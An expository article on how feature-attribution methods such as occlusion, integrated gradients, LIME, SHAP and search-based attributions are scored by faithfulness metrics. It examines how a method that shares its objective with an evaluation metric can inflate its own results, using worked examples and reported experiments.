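# Evaluating attribution methods with metrics that match their own objective

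## What attribution methods compute and how they are scored

Given a trained machine-learning model and one of its outputs, an attribution method assigns credit for that output, as a number, to each word or pixel of the input, each example in the training set, or each component inside the network. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats these cases as one problem. People want the numbers mostly for checking models. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a skin cancer detector that may rely on the marks surgeons leave on the skin. An attribution that gives most of the credit to those marks would expose the fault.

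There are many attribution methods, and they often disagree, so a paper that proposes a new one usually has to show that it scores better than older ones. Sometimes the score is close to the quantity the new method was built to optimise. To judge how much such a result means, readers need to know something about how the methods and scores work.

### Six ways to score three words

A sentiment model reads a film review and returns the probability that it is positive. For the review "slow but superb", deleting words might change the output as follows (the numbers are invented).

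| Words the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| slow but superb | 0.90 |
| slow but | 0.20 |
| slow superb | 0.88 |
| but superb | 0.92 |
| slow | 0.15 |
| but | 0.50 |
| superb | 0.95 |
| (nothing) | 0.50 |

An attribution here is a list of three numbers, one per word. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector of each feature's contribution to the prediction, relative to a reference input in which the features count as absent. The reference might be a black picture for images or a vector of zeros for text.

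*Gradient* methods measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. A language model turns each word into a vector, its embedding, and the length of the gradient with respect to that vector can serve as the word's score. *Gradient times input* multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value, by analogy with a linear model, where a feature adds its coefficient times its value to the sum. Both methods can miss a feature's effect where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so both methods give $x$ a score of zero even though it alone caused the change.

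*Integrated gradients*, their remedy, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The resulting scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

*Occlusion* needs no gradients. It removes one word at a time and records the drop in output, which is 0.70 for "superb", 0.02 for "but" and −0.02 for "slow". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced *LIME*, which samples many altered versions of the sentence, records the model's output on each, and fits a linear model to the results. This linear model is a surrogate, a simple approximation of the complex model near this input, and its coefficients are the attribution.

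*SHAP*, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A word's score is the average change in the model's output when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words can be added one by one to an empty review. In the example, the scores are 0.575 for "superb", 0.01 for "but" and −0.185 for "slow", which sum to the 0.40 difference in output between the full review and the empty one. "Slow" therefore has a score near zero under occlusion but a substantial negative score under SHAP. The word would lower the output considerably on its own, but it has little effect when "superb" is present, and occlusion measures its effect only in that case.

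### Why there is no answer key

Zhou and Shah point out that there is usually no way to check which of those two numbers for "slow" is correct. People compute attributions because they do not know how the model reasons, so they have no record of its reasoning to compare the numbers with.

Ignorance of the model is only part of the difficulty, though. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the reference at zero and the input at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Nothing about this function is hidden. Integrated gradients nevertheless assigns the whole output to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly, and the three researchers call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". When features interact, dividing the credit takes a convention as well as facts. (Experimenters can sometimes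 build a model that must use particular features, which settles a coarser question: whether an attribution finds them.)

Evaluators can instead compare attributions with human judgement by asking annotators to mark the words that justify a label, or draw a box around the object in a picture, and measuring the overlap. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which collects such annotations for seven text datasets, calls this agreement *plausibility* and distinguishes it from *faithfulness*, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model relied on. For example, a classifier may recognise a car by the road under it. An attribution that highlights the road is then faithful, but highlighting pixels outside the box lowers its overlap score.

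### Deletion, insertion and their relatives

Faithfulness metrics evaluate attributions without ground truth by intervening on the input. If an attribution ranks a feature as important, removing that feature should change the output a lot.

In *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), the *deletion* metric removes pixels from an image, from most to least important according to the attribution, and plots the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed. A smaller area under the curve is better because it means the probability fell steeply. The *insertion* metric starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a larger area is better.

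The versions for text are *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on an input of $L$ words, and let $e$ be an attribution. Write $\tilde{x}_e^{(l)}$ for the input without its $l$ most important words according to $e$, and $\hat{x}_e^{(l)}$ for the input reduced to those $l$ words alone. In Zhou and Shah's notation:

$$\kappa(x,e) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_e^{(l)})\right] \qquad \text{(comprehensiveness)}$$

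$$\sigma(x,e) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(\hat{x}_e^{(l)})\right] \qquad \text{(sufficiency)}$$

Comprehensiveness is the average drop in output as the top-ranked words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the average gap from the full input's output as the top-ranked words are added, and lower is better. For "slow but superb", occlusion and SHAP both rank "superb" first, "but" second and "slow" last. Removing zero, one, two and three words in that order lowers the output by 0, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.40, so comprehensiveness is about 0.46. Adding them in the same order leaves gaps of 0.40, −0.05, −0.02 and 0, so sufficiency is about 0.08. Both methods get the same results even though they disagree about "slow", because the two metrics use only the order of the words, not the size of their scores.

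These metrics are also closely related to the ones for images. Comprehensiveness equals $f(x)$ minus the average height of the deletion curve, so the two rank attributions for a given input identically if the evaluator removes features in the same way and at the same steps. However, papers use the name comprehensiveness for different procedures, and the steps often differ. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and average the results, while Zhou and Shah remove words one by one. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) divides the result by $f(x)$ and replaces each removed token with the embedding of a blank space.

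Some metrics do test the size of the scores. *Sensitivity-n*, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, removes random sets of $n$ pixels and correlates the change in output with the summed attributions of the missing pixels. *Infidelity* measures a squared error instead. For a random perturbation $I$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$, and attribution scores $\phi$,

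$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is the change that the attribution predicts and the bracket after it is the change that the model shows.

### What a method and a metric can share

An attribution method's objective is whatever its definition maximises, fits or computes. A *matched metric* equals the objective of a method it scores, or shares a main ingredient with it. There are four such ingredients, and a metric and a method can share several of them.

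In the simplest case, the method and the metric use the same quantity. For example, a completeness metric measures how far the sum of the attribution scores is from $F(x) - F(x')$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that methods built to satisfy completeness pass this test trivially, while others score worse. Occlusion has the same advantage on any metric that correlates attributions with the output drops from removing single words, since those drops are its scores. A metric can also be used in training. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) includes the insertion and deletion metrics in a training objective.

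Attribution methods and metrics also differ in how they remove a feature. No model has an input for "this word is absent", so something has to replace the word. Many papers call the substitute a baseline, but that word also means the older methods in a comparison, so *replacement value* is clearer. For text, Zhou and Shah delete the word, and they list the alternatives: a marker for an unknown or masked word, a zero embedding, or a plausible substitute from a language model. For images, Petsiuk and colleagues use different replacements for their two metrics. They start insertion from a blurred picture, because pixels added to a plain grey canvas can form a shape that the classifier mistakes for an object, such as an oval patch for a balloon. For deletion they paint the pixels a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a blurred patch from the information that remains. RISE, the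 attribution method in the same paper, darkens random parts of the image towards zero. A method and a metric can share the same kind of removal even when their formulas are very different.

Which features are removed together, and how often, is a separate choice. LIME samples altered inputs from some distribution, RISE draws random masks, and infidelity averages over perturbations drawn from $\mu$. Sarpong and Commey explain that, for a fixed $\mu$, the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity is the solution of a least-squares regression on the perturbations. A linear surrogate fitted to samples from the same $\mu$ therefore minimises nearly the same error that it is later scored on. In training-data attribution, the corresponding metric is the linear datamodeling score, whose perturbations are random subsets of the training set.

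The last ingredient is a trained evaluator, a model that predicts the output from the features an explanation keeps. Some text classifiers combine a selector that picks out words with a predictor that receives only those words, and DeYoung and colleagues describe one design in which the two are trained together. If an evaluation then measures how well that predictor does on the selected words, it uses part of the method to test the method. DeYoung and colleagues avoided this in their own benchmark by scoring such models only on agreement with human annotations. They regarded the models as faithful by construction, since the predictor receives nothing but the selected words.

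A metric has to relate to what a method is for, so a match between the metric and the method's objective is not a fault in itself. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue that a metric can reasonably evaluate an explanation only if the goals of the two are compatible. Their example is a linear model, where the gradient returns the weights and gradient times input returns weight times value. Only the latter satisfies completeness, but the weights are just as informative and are not meant to divide up the output. A match becomes a problem when one metric is used to rank several methods and is much closer to one method's objective than to the others'.

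### Three separate problems

A match is a relation between the definitions of a method and a metric, and a reader can often find it by comparing their formulas before anyone runs an experiment. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, where a method or its settings fit the accidents of particular test samples. Fresh samples expose overfitting but not a match, because the method still targets the same quantity on the new inputs and the metric still rewards it.

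*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audits methods that trace social bias in language models to individual attention heads (small units that move information between words). In the design it audits, a judge labels the model's answers fair or unfair, and researchers use those labels to decide which heads to blame. They then switch those heads off and measure success with the same kind of label. The original work used separate questions for selecting heads and for evaluating the result. Alam calls the remaining problem "*construct* circularity rather than data leakage" because one instrument defines both the target and the test.

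For many attribution methods, a split between training and test data hardly applies. Occlusion and LIME start afresh on every input and query the model on the same example that the metric will score. Explainers that are themselves trained networks can overfit in the ordinary sense, and so can settings tuned on test data. Zhou and Shah use the word differently when they worry that an explanation may "overfit to the particular metric" and do badly on closely related ones. Testing with a different metric might reveal this problem, but testing on more inputs would not.

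Authors report selectively when they try several metrics and print only the one on which their method wins, or when they design a metric so that their method will win. Wang and Wang complain that researchers introduce many metrics as by-products of their own methods, to show off those methods' advantages. Selective reporting is separate from matching. Authors who fix their metric in advance and publish every number can still have chosen one that matches their method's objective, and a method tested on ten metrics can win by luck on one unrelated to it. The *RISE* paper introduced its method together with the deletion and insertion metrics, all of which mask pixels, but it also reported a test against human-drawn boxes, which masks nothing. Common authorship is a reason to compare the definitions of a method and a metric, but it doesn't show that they match.

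The literature has no settled name for the problem of matched metrics. Alam describes it as circularity. Zhou and Shah call a metric "solvable" when one can search directly for the explanation that maximises it, and use "definition-evaluation duality" to mean that any metric can define a method and vice versa. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) cites the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and describes the "gaming" of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. "Self-selection bias" would be a confusing name for authors' choosing the test for their own method, because in statistics it already refers to samples whose members decide for themselves whether to take part.

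## Methods whose output maximises the metric

Researchers usually start from an idea of what importance means, build an attribution method on it, and then score the method on a metric. In the closest kind of match these steps collapse into one, because the method returns the attribution with the highest possible score for each input. Zhou and Shah call such an attribution metric-solving. If higher values of a metric $m$ are better, an attribution $e^*$ solves $m$ for an input $x$ of $L$ words when

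$$m(x, e^*) \ge m(x, e) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathbb{R}^L$$

A method's output maximises the metric on an input when no other list of $L$ numbers scores higher on that input. Some methods meet this condition because their formula matches the metric's, and others search for the list that maximises the metric.

### Optimal by definition

Occlusion belongs to the first group. Zhou and Shah prove that its scores maximise two metrics that other researchers had already proposed for comparing methods. *Deletion rank correlation* is the Spearman (rank) correlation between the attribution scores and the drops in output when each word is removed on its own. *Decision flip by the most important token* checks whether removing only the top-ranked word changes the predicted class.

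Occlusion scores each word by how much the output drops when that word is removed, so the rank correlation between its scores and those drops is 1, the maximum. Its top-scoring word is the one whose removal lowers the output most, so if removing any single word changes the decision, removing this one does.

The theorem's claim about flips is exact only when the model chooses between two classes, where the decision changes as soon as the predicted class's probability falls below one half. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Removing one word might change these to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, which leaves the first class ahead, while removing another might change them to 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20, which flips the decision. Occlusion ranks the second word lower because removing it reduces the first class's probability less. Zhou and Shah's experiments use two classes,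 so the theorem holds there.

A small example shows how much the choice of metric matters. Suppose a model's output is 0.8 if word A or word B is present, plus 0.1 if word C is present. A and B might be "great" and "superb", either of which is enough to make a review positive.

| Attribution for A, B, C | Order of removal | Deletion rank correlation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
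|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.1 (occlusion) | C, A, B | 1.00 | 0.275 | 0.425 |
| 3, 2, 1 | A, B, C | −0.87 | 0.425 | 0.275 |
| 3, 1, 2 | A, C, B | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Occlusion gives A and B scores of zero, because removing either one alone doesn't change the output. Removing words in occlusion's order lowers the output by 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, an average of 0.275. In the order A, B, C, the drops are 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.9, an average of 0.425, which is the highest possible for any order. So each attribution scores best on its own metric and badly on the other's. Both also describe the model correctly, since C is the only word that changes the output when removed alone, and A and B together account for most of the prediction.

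The best order for sufficiency is different again. It is A, C, B, because once A is in the text, B adds nothing and C adds 0.1. SHAP gives A, B and C scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so it reaches the best possible comprehensiveness here, even though it wasn't designed to maximise that metric.

The disagreement also occurs with other functions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that for any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the two metrics rank in opposite order. By contrast, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, an attribution with the best deletion score also has the best insertion score. In the three-word example, the conflict comes from the interaction between A and B.

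Zhou and Shah's definition-evaluation duality also runs in the other direction, from methods to metrics. Take any attribution method $d$ and define

$$m(x, e) = -\lVert e - d(x) \rVert$$

For any attribution method $d$, one can define a metric as the negative distance between an attribution and the one $d$ produces. On this metric, $d$ scores zero, the maximum, and any different attribution scores less, so every method is optimal on some metric.

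Deletion rank correlation compares the order of an attribution's scores with the order of occlusion's scores. This is nearly the same as measuring how far other methods' results lie from occlusion's, a test that would impress few readers if occlusion's inventors proposed it. The comparison with occlusion is easy to miss because the metric's formula contains only the model's outputs.

### One metric, many winners

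The distance metric is an artificial construction, but Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, found much the same thing in a metric that they proposed for general use. Infidelity is a squared error averaged over random perturbations $I$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best attribution directly. In a simplified form of their result, and provided the matrix has an inverse,

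$$\phi^* = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[I I^{\top}\right]\right)^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[I\,\big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right]$$

This least-squares solution depends on the distribution of perturbations, and Yeh and colleagues show that several well-known methods are each optimal for a different distribution.

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| The whole input moves to one fixed reference | Any that satisfies completeness, such as integrated gradients |
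| One feature changes by a vanishingly small amount | The gradient |
| One feature becomes zero | Occlusion |
| A random subset of features becomes zero, with Shapley weights | The Shapley value |

In every row except the gradient's, multiplying the optimal $\phi^*$ by the size of the change in each feature gives the familiar scores. An evaluator might have good reasons to choose any of the distributions in the table. A paper that reports infidelity without explaining its choice of perturbation therefore leaves out the reason for a choice that can determine which method scores best.

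Yeh and colleagues used the formula to derive two new attributions. One assumes the reference input carries random noise, and the other assumes the perturbations remove square patches of an image. They then measured infidelity with the same perturbations. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the noisy-reference attribution had an infidelity of 0.51, against 1.52 for the best other method. The square-patch attribution scored 0.46 on MNIST and 2.27 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. SHAP came second on both, with 1.20 and 5.78. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the square-patch attribution scored 0.04, against 0.15 for the next-best method.

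Yeh and colleagues say they expected these large margins, since both attributions optimise the infidelity being measured. When they switched to the perturbations that correspond to Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. This reversal shows that whichever method shares the test's distribution scores best.

Their test with people is more informative. They built images with a picture of a bird or a frog on one half and a caption on the other, then trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people tried to work out from an attribution which half a model was using. Participants were right 88 per cent of the time with the infidelity-optimal attribution. With the gradient, a smoothed gradient and integrated gradients, they were right between 47 and 53 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

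This is a real test because the correct answer is known, but it favoured the optimal attribution. Yeh and colleagues computed that attribution with perturbations that removed the left or right half of the image, so it scored exactly the two options people had to choose between, while the other methods had no information about the halves. Each percentage is also based on only 32 answers.

### Searching for the optimum

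No simple formula gives the attribution with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Zhou and Shah use a *beam search* to look for the order of words that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Sentences in their experiment average 19 words, and a sentence of that length has about $10^{17}$ possible orders, far too many to try one by one.

Two properties of the metrics make the search practical. Both metrics depend only on the order of the words, so the search can ignore the size of the attribution scores. Both are also sums in which each term depends only on the words ranked so far, so the search can score a partial ranking and drop it early if it looks poor.

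The search tries every word in first place and keeps the $B$ best candidates, where $B$ is the beam size. It then extends each candidate with every remaining word in second place, again keeps the $B$ best, and continues until every word has a rank. In the best order it finds, the first word gets the value $L$ and the last gets 1. Zhou and Shah then subtract a constant from all the values, because some words count against the prediction and should have negative scores. They choose the constant that gives as many words as possible the same sign as occlusion does.

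The three-word example shows why a wider beam helps when the target is comprehensiveness alone. Removing A or B first does not lower the output, while removing C first lowers it by 0.1, so a beam of one keeps C and ends at 0.275, no better than occlusion. A beam of two also keeps A. At the second step, A followed by B has a partial sum of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for C followed by either word, so the search finds the optimum of 0.425.

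Zhou and Shah tested the search on a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The sentences come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), with the neutral ones left out. Zhou and Shah used a beam size of 100 and call the resulting attribution E\*. The table below gives its scores on the target metric and on three metrics that the search did not use.

| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Decision flips after removing top word | Share of words removed before a flip (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation |
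|---|---|---|---|---|
| E\* (search) | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 |
| Random | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

E\* also had the best comprehensiveness (0.740) and the best sufficiency (0.020), so the conflict between those two metrics in the three-word example had little effect on the averages. With a beam of one, the search reached 0.697 in 0.38 seconds per sentence, while LIME took 4.75 seconds to reach 0.649. A beam of 100 took 4.37 seconds.

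### If the metric states what we want

Zhou and Shah conclude from the first column that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, there is no reason to use LIME or SHAP when a direct search scores higher and takes less computation. They recommend the search to practitioners and have released a software package for it.

The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Zhou and Shah split this into three worries. E\* might do well on one formula and badly on closely related ones, it might exploit quirks of the model, or it might fail when the right answer is known. They conclude that their experiments largely dispel all three, but the results are more mixed.

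Of the table's three metrics outside the target, E\* comes first on one, the share of words removed before the decision flips, which follows the same sequence of deletions as comprehensiveness. It is slightly behind LIME and occlusion on flips after removing the top word. Occlusion solves that metric, so its 26.4 per cent is the highest score any method could get. On rank correlation, where occlusion automatically scores 1.000, E\* is clearly behind LIME. These results show no collapse in E\*'s performance outside the target, but they don't show that it is better in general, and all the metrics delete words from the same sentences in the same way.

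Zhou and Shah tried a fourth metric, *insertion rank correlation*, and found that random attributions did best on it. The metric adds words from least to most important and gives a higher score the more steadily the output rises. Words that count against the prediction come first in that order, so a good attribution makes the output fall before it rises. Zhou and Shah rejected the metric for this reason, which is sound and would apply whichever method had done best.

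To test whether E\* was exploiting quirks of the model, they added random noise to the rank of every word and measured the scores again. If a word ranked high only because removing it had an unusual effect in one particular fragment of the sentence, a small change in the ranking should make the scores much worse. E\*'s scores on comprehensiveness and the share of words removed worsened slightly faster than those of the other methods, but they remained better even when the noise had a standard deviation of four ranks. They also compared attributions with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is, and E\* agreed with the ratings better than every other method except LIME.

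These checks make narrow, accidental exploitation unlikely. The noise test is weaker against broader exploitation, where the model behaves oddly on sentence fragments in general, because the test scores the reshuffled rankings on sentence fragments too.

The hardest test for the defence is whether a method can recover known answers. Zhou and Shah gave the sentences random labels and then altered the text so that only the alterations predicted the label. They inserted a word or a whole sentence, or replaced common words such as "a" and "the", according to the label. A model trained on this data has to use the altered words to do well, so they could count how many of those words a method ranked at the top. They ran each version twice, once altering sentences in both classes and once in only one.

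With single inserted words, E\*, LIME and occlusion all had perfect precision. With whole sentences inserted in one class only, E\* led with 0.92, against 0.84 for LIME. With sentences inserted in both classes, it scored 0.67, behind LIME and occlusion at 0.72, and it was behind SHAP in both versions with replaced words. Of the six set-ups, E\* was the sole leader only in the one with sentences inserted in one class. Zhou and Shah explain that the words inserted there are exactly the ones whose removal changes the prediction most, which is what comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure.

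The gradient's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the target metric measures quality. It had by far the lowest target score of the real methods. But when Zhou and Shah inserted sentences in both classes, all the inserted words were in the top 37 per cent of the gradient's ranking, compared with the top 64 per cent of E\*'s.

Results from one model on one dataset are enough to show that a search can beat standard methods on a metric without added drawbacks, but they give much less support for using the search everywhere. In short sentences with a clear sentiment, a few strong words often settle the prediction, so a ranking of single words works well. Zhou and Shah show examples with longer texts, images and tabular data, but their measurements come from the sentiment model and the versions they trained on altered data.

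The argument also holds only if the metric states what we want, and testing on more datasets would not show whether it does. A metric can measure something desirable and still fail this condition. For example, Yeh and colleagues proposed a second metric, *max-sensitivity*, for how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Stability is desirable, but an attribution that gives the same numbers for every input gets the best possible score and explains nothing. Yeh and colleagues therefore lower sensitivity only as far as infidelity also improves.

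Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to satisfy, but they too leave things out, such as how much more important one word is than the next. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that this is why E\* gives only a ranking. They suggest adding further metrics to the target, and Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith, a framework that trains an explainer on ten metrics at once. Someone must still decide how much each metric counts. In the three-word example, no order is best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that only the purpose of an explanation, such as telling a loan applicant why a bank refused, can justify preferring one measure to another.

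Zhou and Shah's argument works best as a dilemma for authors who report these metrics. Those who measure quality by comprehensiveness should adopt the search. If they hesitate because they doubt that its results are better explanations, then a higher comprehensiveness score is also weak evidence for their own method. Zhou and Shah come close to this position, since they want evaluations to show that an explanation helps people do something useful, such as finding a spurious correlation.

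### The same contest on more datasets

Hase, Xie and Bansal had already run a broader comparison in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They used BERT language models on six text-classification datasets, trained ten models per dataset with different random seeds, and typically allowed each method 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Their searches optimise the metric separately for word sets of several sizes, from 5 to 50 per cent of the text for sufficiency, instead of looking for a single ranking.

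"The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations" introduced four search methods. Gradient Search adjusts a score for each word by gradient descent and uses the scores to sample sets of words. Taylor Search uses gradients to predict which swap of a kept word for a removed one would improve the metric most. Ordered Search uses a quarter of its budget to run LIME, then tries sets of words in an order based on LIME's scores. Parallel Local Search starts from ten random sets, proposes small swaps, and accepts a new set only if it scores better.

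For comparison, the experiments also include a random search, which draws sets of words at random and keeps the one with the best score. The table shows results for normally trained models on five datasets, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Sufficiency (lower is better): LIME / random search / Parallel Local Search | Comprehensiveness (higher is better): LIME / random search / Parallel Local Search |
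|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 / −1.5 / −1.7 | 82.2 / 87.4 / 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 / −0.6 / −1.2 | 52.0 / 55.8 / 72.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 / −17.1 / −20.8 | 47.6 / 42.8 / 56.3 |
| FEVER | −0.2 / −1.5 / −2.0 | 33.9 / 32.5 / 37.7 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 / −7.4 / −10.2 | 39.8 / 35.3 / 40.0 |

Random search beats LIME on sufficiency on every dataset here, and in nine of ten comparisons when a second set of models is included. It has no theory of importance. Its only advantage is that it can score candidate outputs with the metric before choosing one, and on SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, this makes a difference of more than 21 points. If a new method also optimises sufficiency and beats LIME by a few points, its whole lead may come from this access to the metric.

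Methods that optimise the metric directly don't always score best on it. LIME beats random search on comprehensiveness on three of the five datasets, and Gradient Search and Taylor Search often do worse than LIME on both metrics. Only Parallel Local Search is consistently better than random search. The advantage of a matching objective depends on how well the method's optimiser works, so readers can't infer the size of that advantage from the formulas.

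Hase and colleagues also found evidence for the broader kind of exploitation that Zhou and Shah's noise test could miss. Training rarely includes text with most of its words missing, so models' outputs on such text depend partly on arbitrary factors like the random seed. To reduce this effect, Hase and colleagues trained a second set of models on ordinary texts and on copies with random words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average.

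The metrics were harder to optimise on these models. Random search's comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points on BoolQ, and its sufficiency on SNLI worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar fragments make it easier to find a set of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. So part of a high score on an ordinary model comes from how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs.

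The negative sufficiency scores also raise doubts about whether these explanations are faithful. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of questions about medical trials, Parallel Local Search found sets of words on which the model was about 21 percentage points more confident than on the full text. Such a set strongly supports the predicted class, but it may not describe how the model reached its lower confidence on the full text, as a faithful explanation should. Hase and colleagues still accept optimising the two metrics on models with the extra training, because that training makes the fragments familiar.

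### A subset-selection method and its scores

Zhou and Shah set out to study what happens when a method optimises the metric used to evaluate it. More often, a paper presents a search as a new attribution method and reports standard metrics as evidence that it is better. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes LiMA, which divides an image into regions, 49 by default, and ranks them with a greedy search. Each step adds the region that most increases an objective with four terms.

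| Term in the objective | Weight | What it computes | Closest reported metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 20 | Similarity between the target class and the image with only the chosen regions visible | Insertion |
| Collaboration | 5 | One minus the same similarity for the image without the chosen regions | Deletion |
| Confidence | 0.05 | How certain the model's prediction is on the chosen regions | None |
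| Effectiveness | 0.01 | How different the chosen regions are from one another | None |

The first two terms are close to the paper's insertion and deletion scores. The consistency term measures the model's response to the class on the same partly revealed images that insertion uses, and the greedy search is meant to maximise it at every step. The collaboration term corresponds to deletion in the same way, using the images that remain after the revealed regions are removed. The confidence and effectiveness terms have no counterpart, but their weights are tiny, and Chen and colleagues describe them as weaker, auxiliary criteria.

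LiMA optimises objectives closely related to insertion and deletion, but it does not solve either metric in Zhou and Shah's sense. Its terms use the similarity between feature vectors, while the metrics use the model's output. Its greedy search also does not try every order, and to save time it fills the ranking from both ends, choosing unimportant regions from a small pool of candidates.

In the paper's own experiments, LiMA's insertion score rises as the search becomes more thorough, even though the objective stays the same. On ImageBind, a model that links images with text and sound, the score is 0.645 when the pool holds one region, 0.746 with the default pool of eight, and 0.810 with a full greedy search in one direction.

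For images that a model gets wrong, Chen and colleagues report the *average highest confidence*, the highest output for the correct class on any of the partly revealed images. This metric matches LiMA's objective even more closely, because LiMA receives the correct label and searches for regions that resemble it. On CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with text, LiMA reaches 0.788 with its best division of the image, against 0.488 for RISE. LiMA can therefore find a part of the image that the model would have classified correctly. Chen and colleagues call these regions counterfactual evidence rather than causes of the error.

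µFidelity, a metric further from LiMA's objective, helps put the headline scores in context. It measures the correlation between the importance of sets of features and the drop in output when those features are missing. The comparison covers LiMA and three other methods on ResNet-101, a standard image classifier. One of the three, HSIC-Attribution, measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the model's output.

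| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | µFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiMA | 0.654 | 0.057 | 0.420 |
| RISE | 0.492 | 0.110 | 0.383 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.445 | 0.087 | 0.581 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.148 | 0.052 | 0.182 |

LiMA leads by a wide margin on insertion, the metric closest to the most heavily weighted term in its objective. It is narrowly behind integrated gradients on deletion and well behind HSIC-Attribution on µFidelity. The other ImageNet models show a similar contrast. On each of them, LiMA beats its best rival on insertion by 20 to 39 per cent, excluding an earlier version of LiMA. On µFidelity, it leads by less than 4 per cent on five of the eight combinations of model and dataset with scores, and trails on the other three.

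Chen and colleagues caution that µFidelity may not capture the full quality of an attribution, because a network's output need not be a sum of contributions from its inputs. This is a fair criticism, so LiMA's weaker µFidelity scores do not count heavily against it. But LiMA's large lead on insertion is mainly evidence that its greedy search optimises its objective well. On µFidelity, which is less closely tied to that objective, LiMA has a small advantage or none.

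## When method and metric remove features in the same way

A reader can see that LiMA matches the insertion metric by comparing their formulas. A match is harder to see when the method and the metric share only the way they perturb the input, for example when both set features to zero. Such a method can still have an advantage over methods that use a different perturbation, even though it doesn't search for a high score.

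### One linear model, two rankings

The model $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ outputs 1.6 for the input $(0.2, 1.0)$. One evaluator measures importance by setting each feature to zero. Another adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature and records the average absolute change in the output.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output when the feature becomes zero | 0.6 | 1.0 |
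| Average size of the change under noise | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Score from occlusion or gradient times input | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Score from the gradient | 3 | 1 |

When the evaluator zeroes features, $x_2$ matters more, and occlusion and gradient times input rank the features correctly. When it perturbs them with noise, $x_1$ matters more, and the plain gradient ranks them correctly. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives the same order as occlusion, because this model's gradient is constant along the line from the reference to the input.

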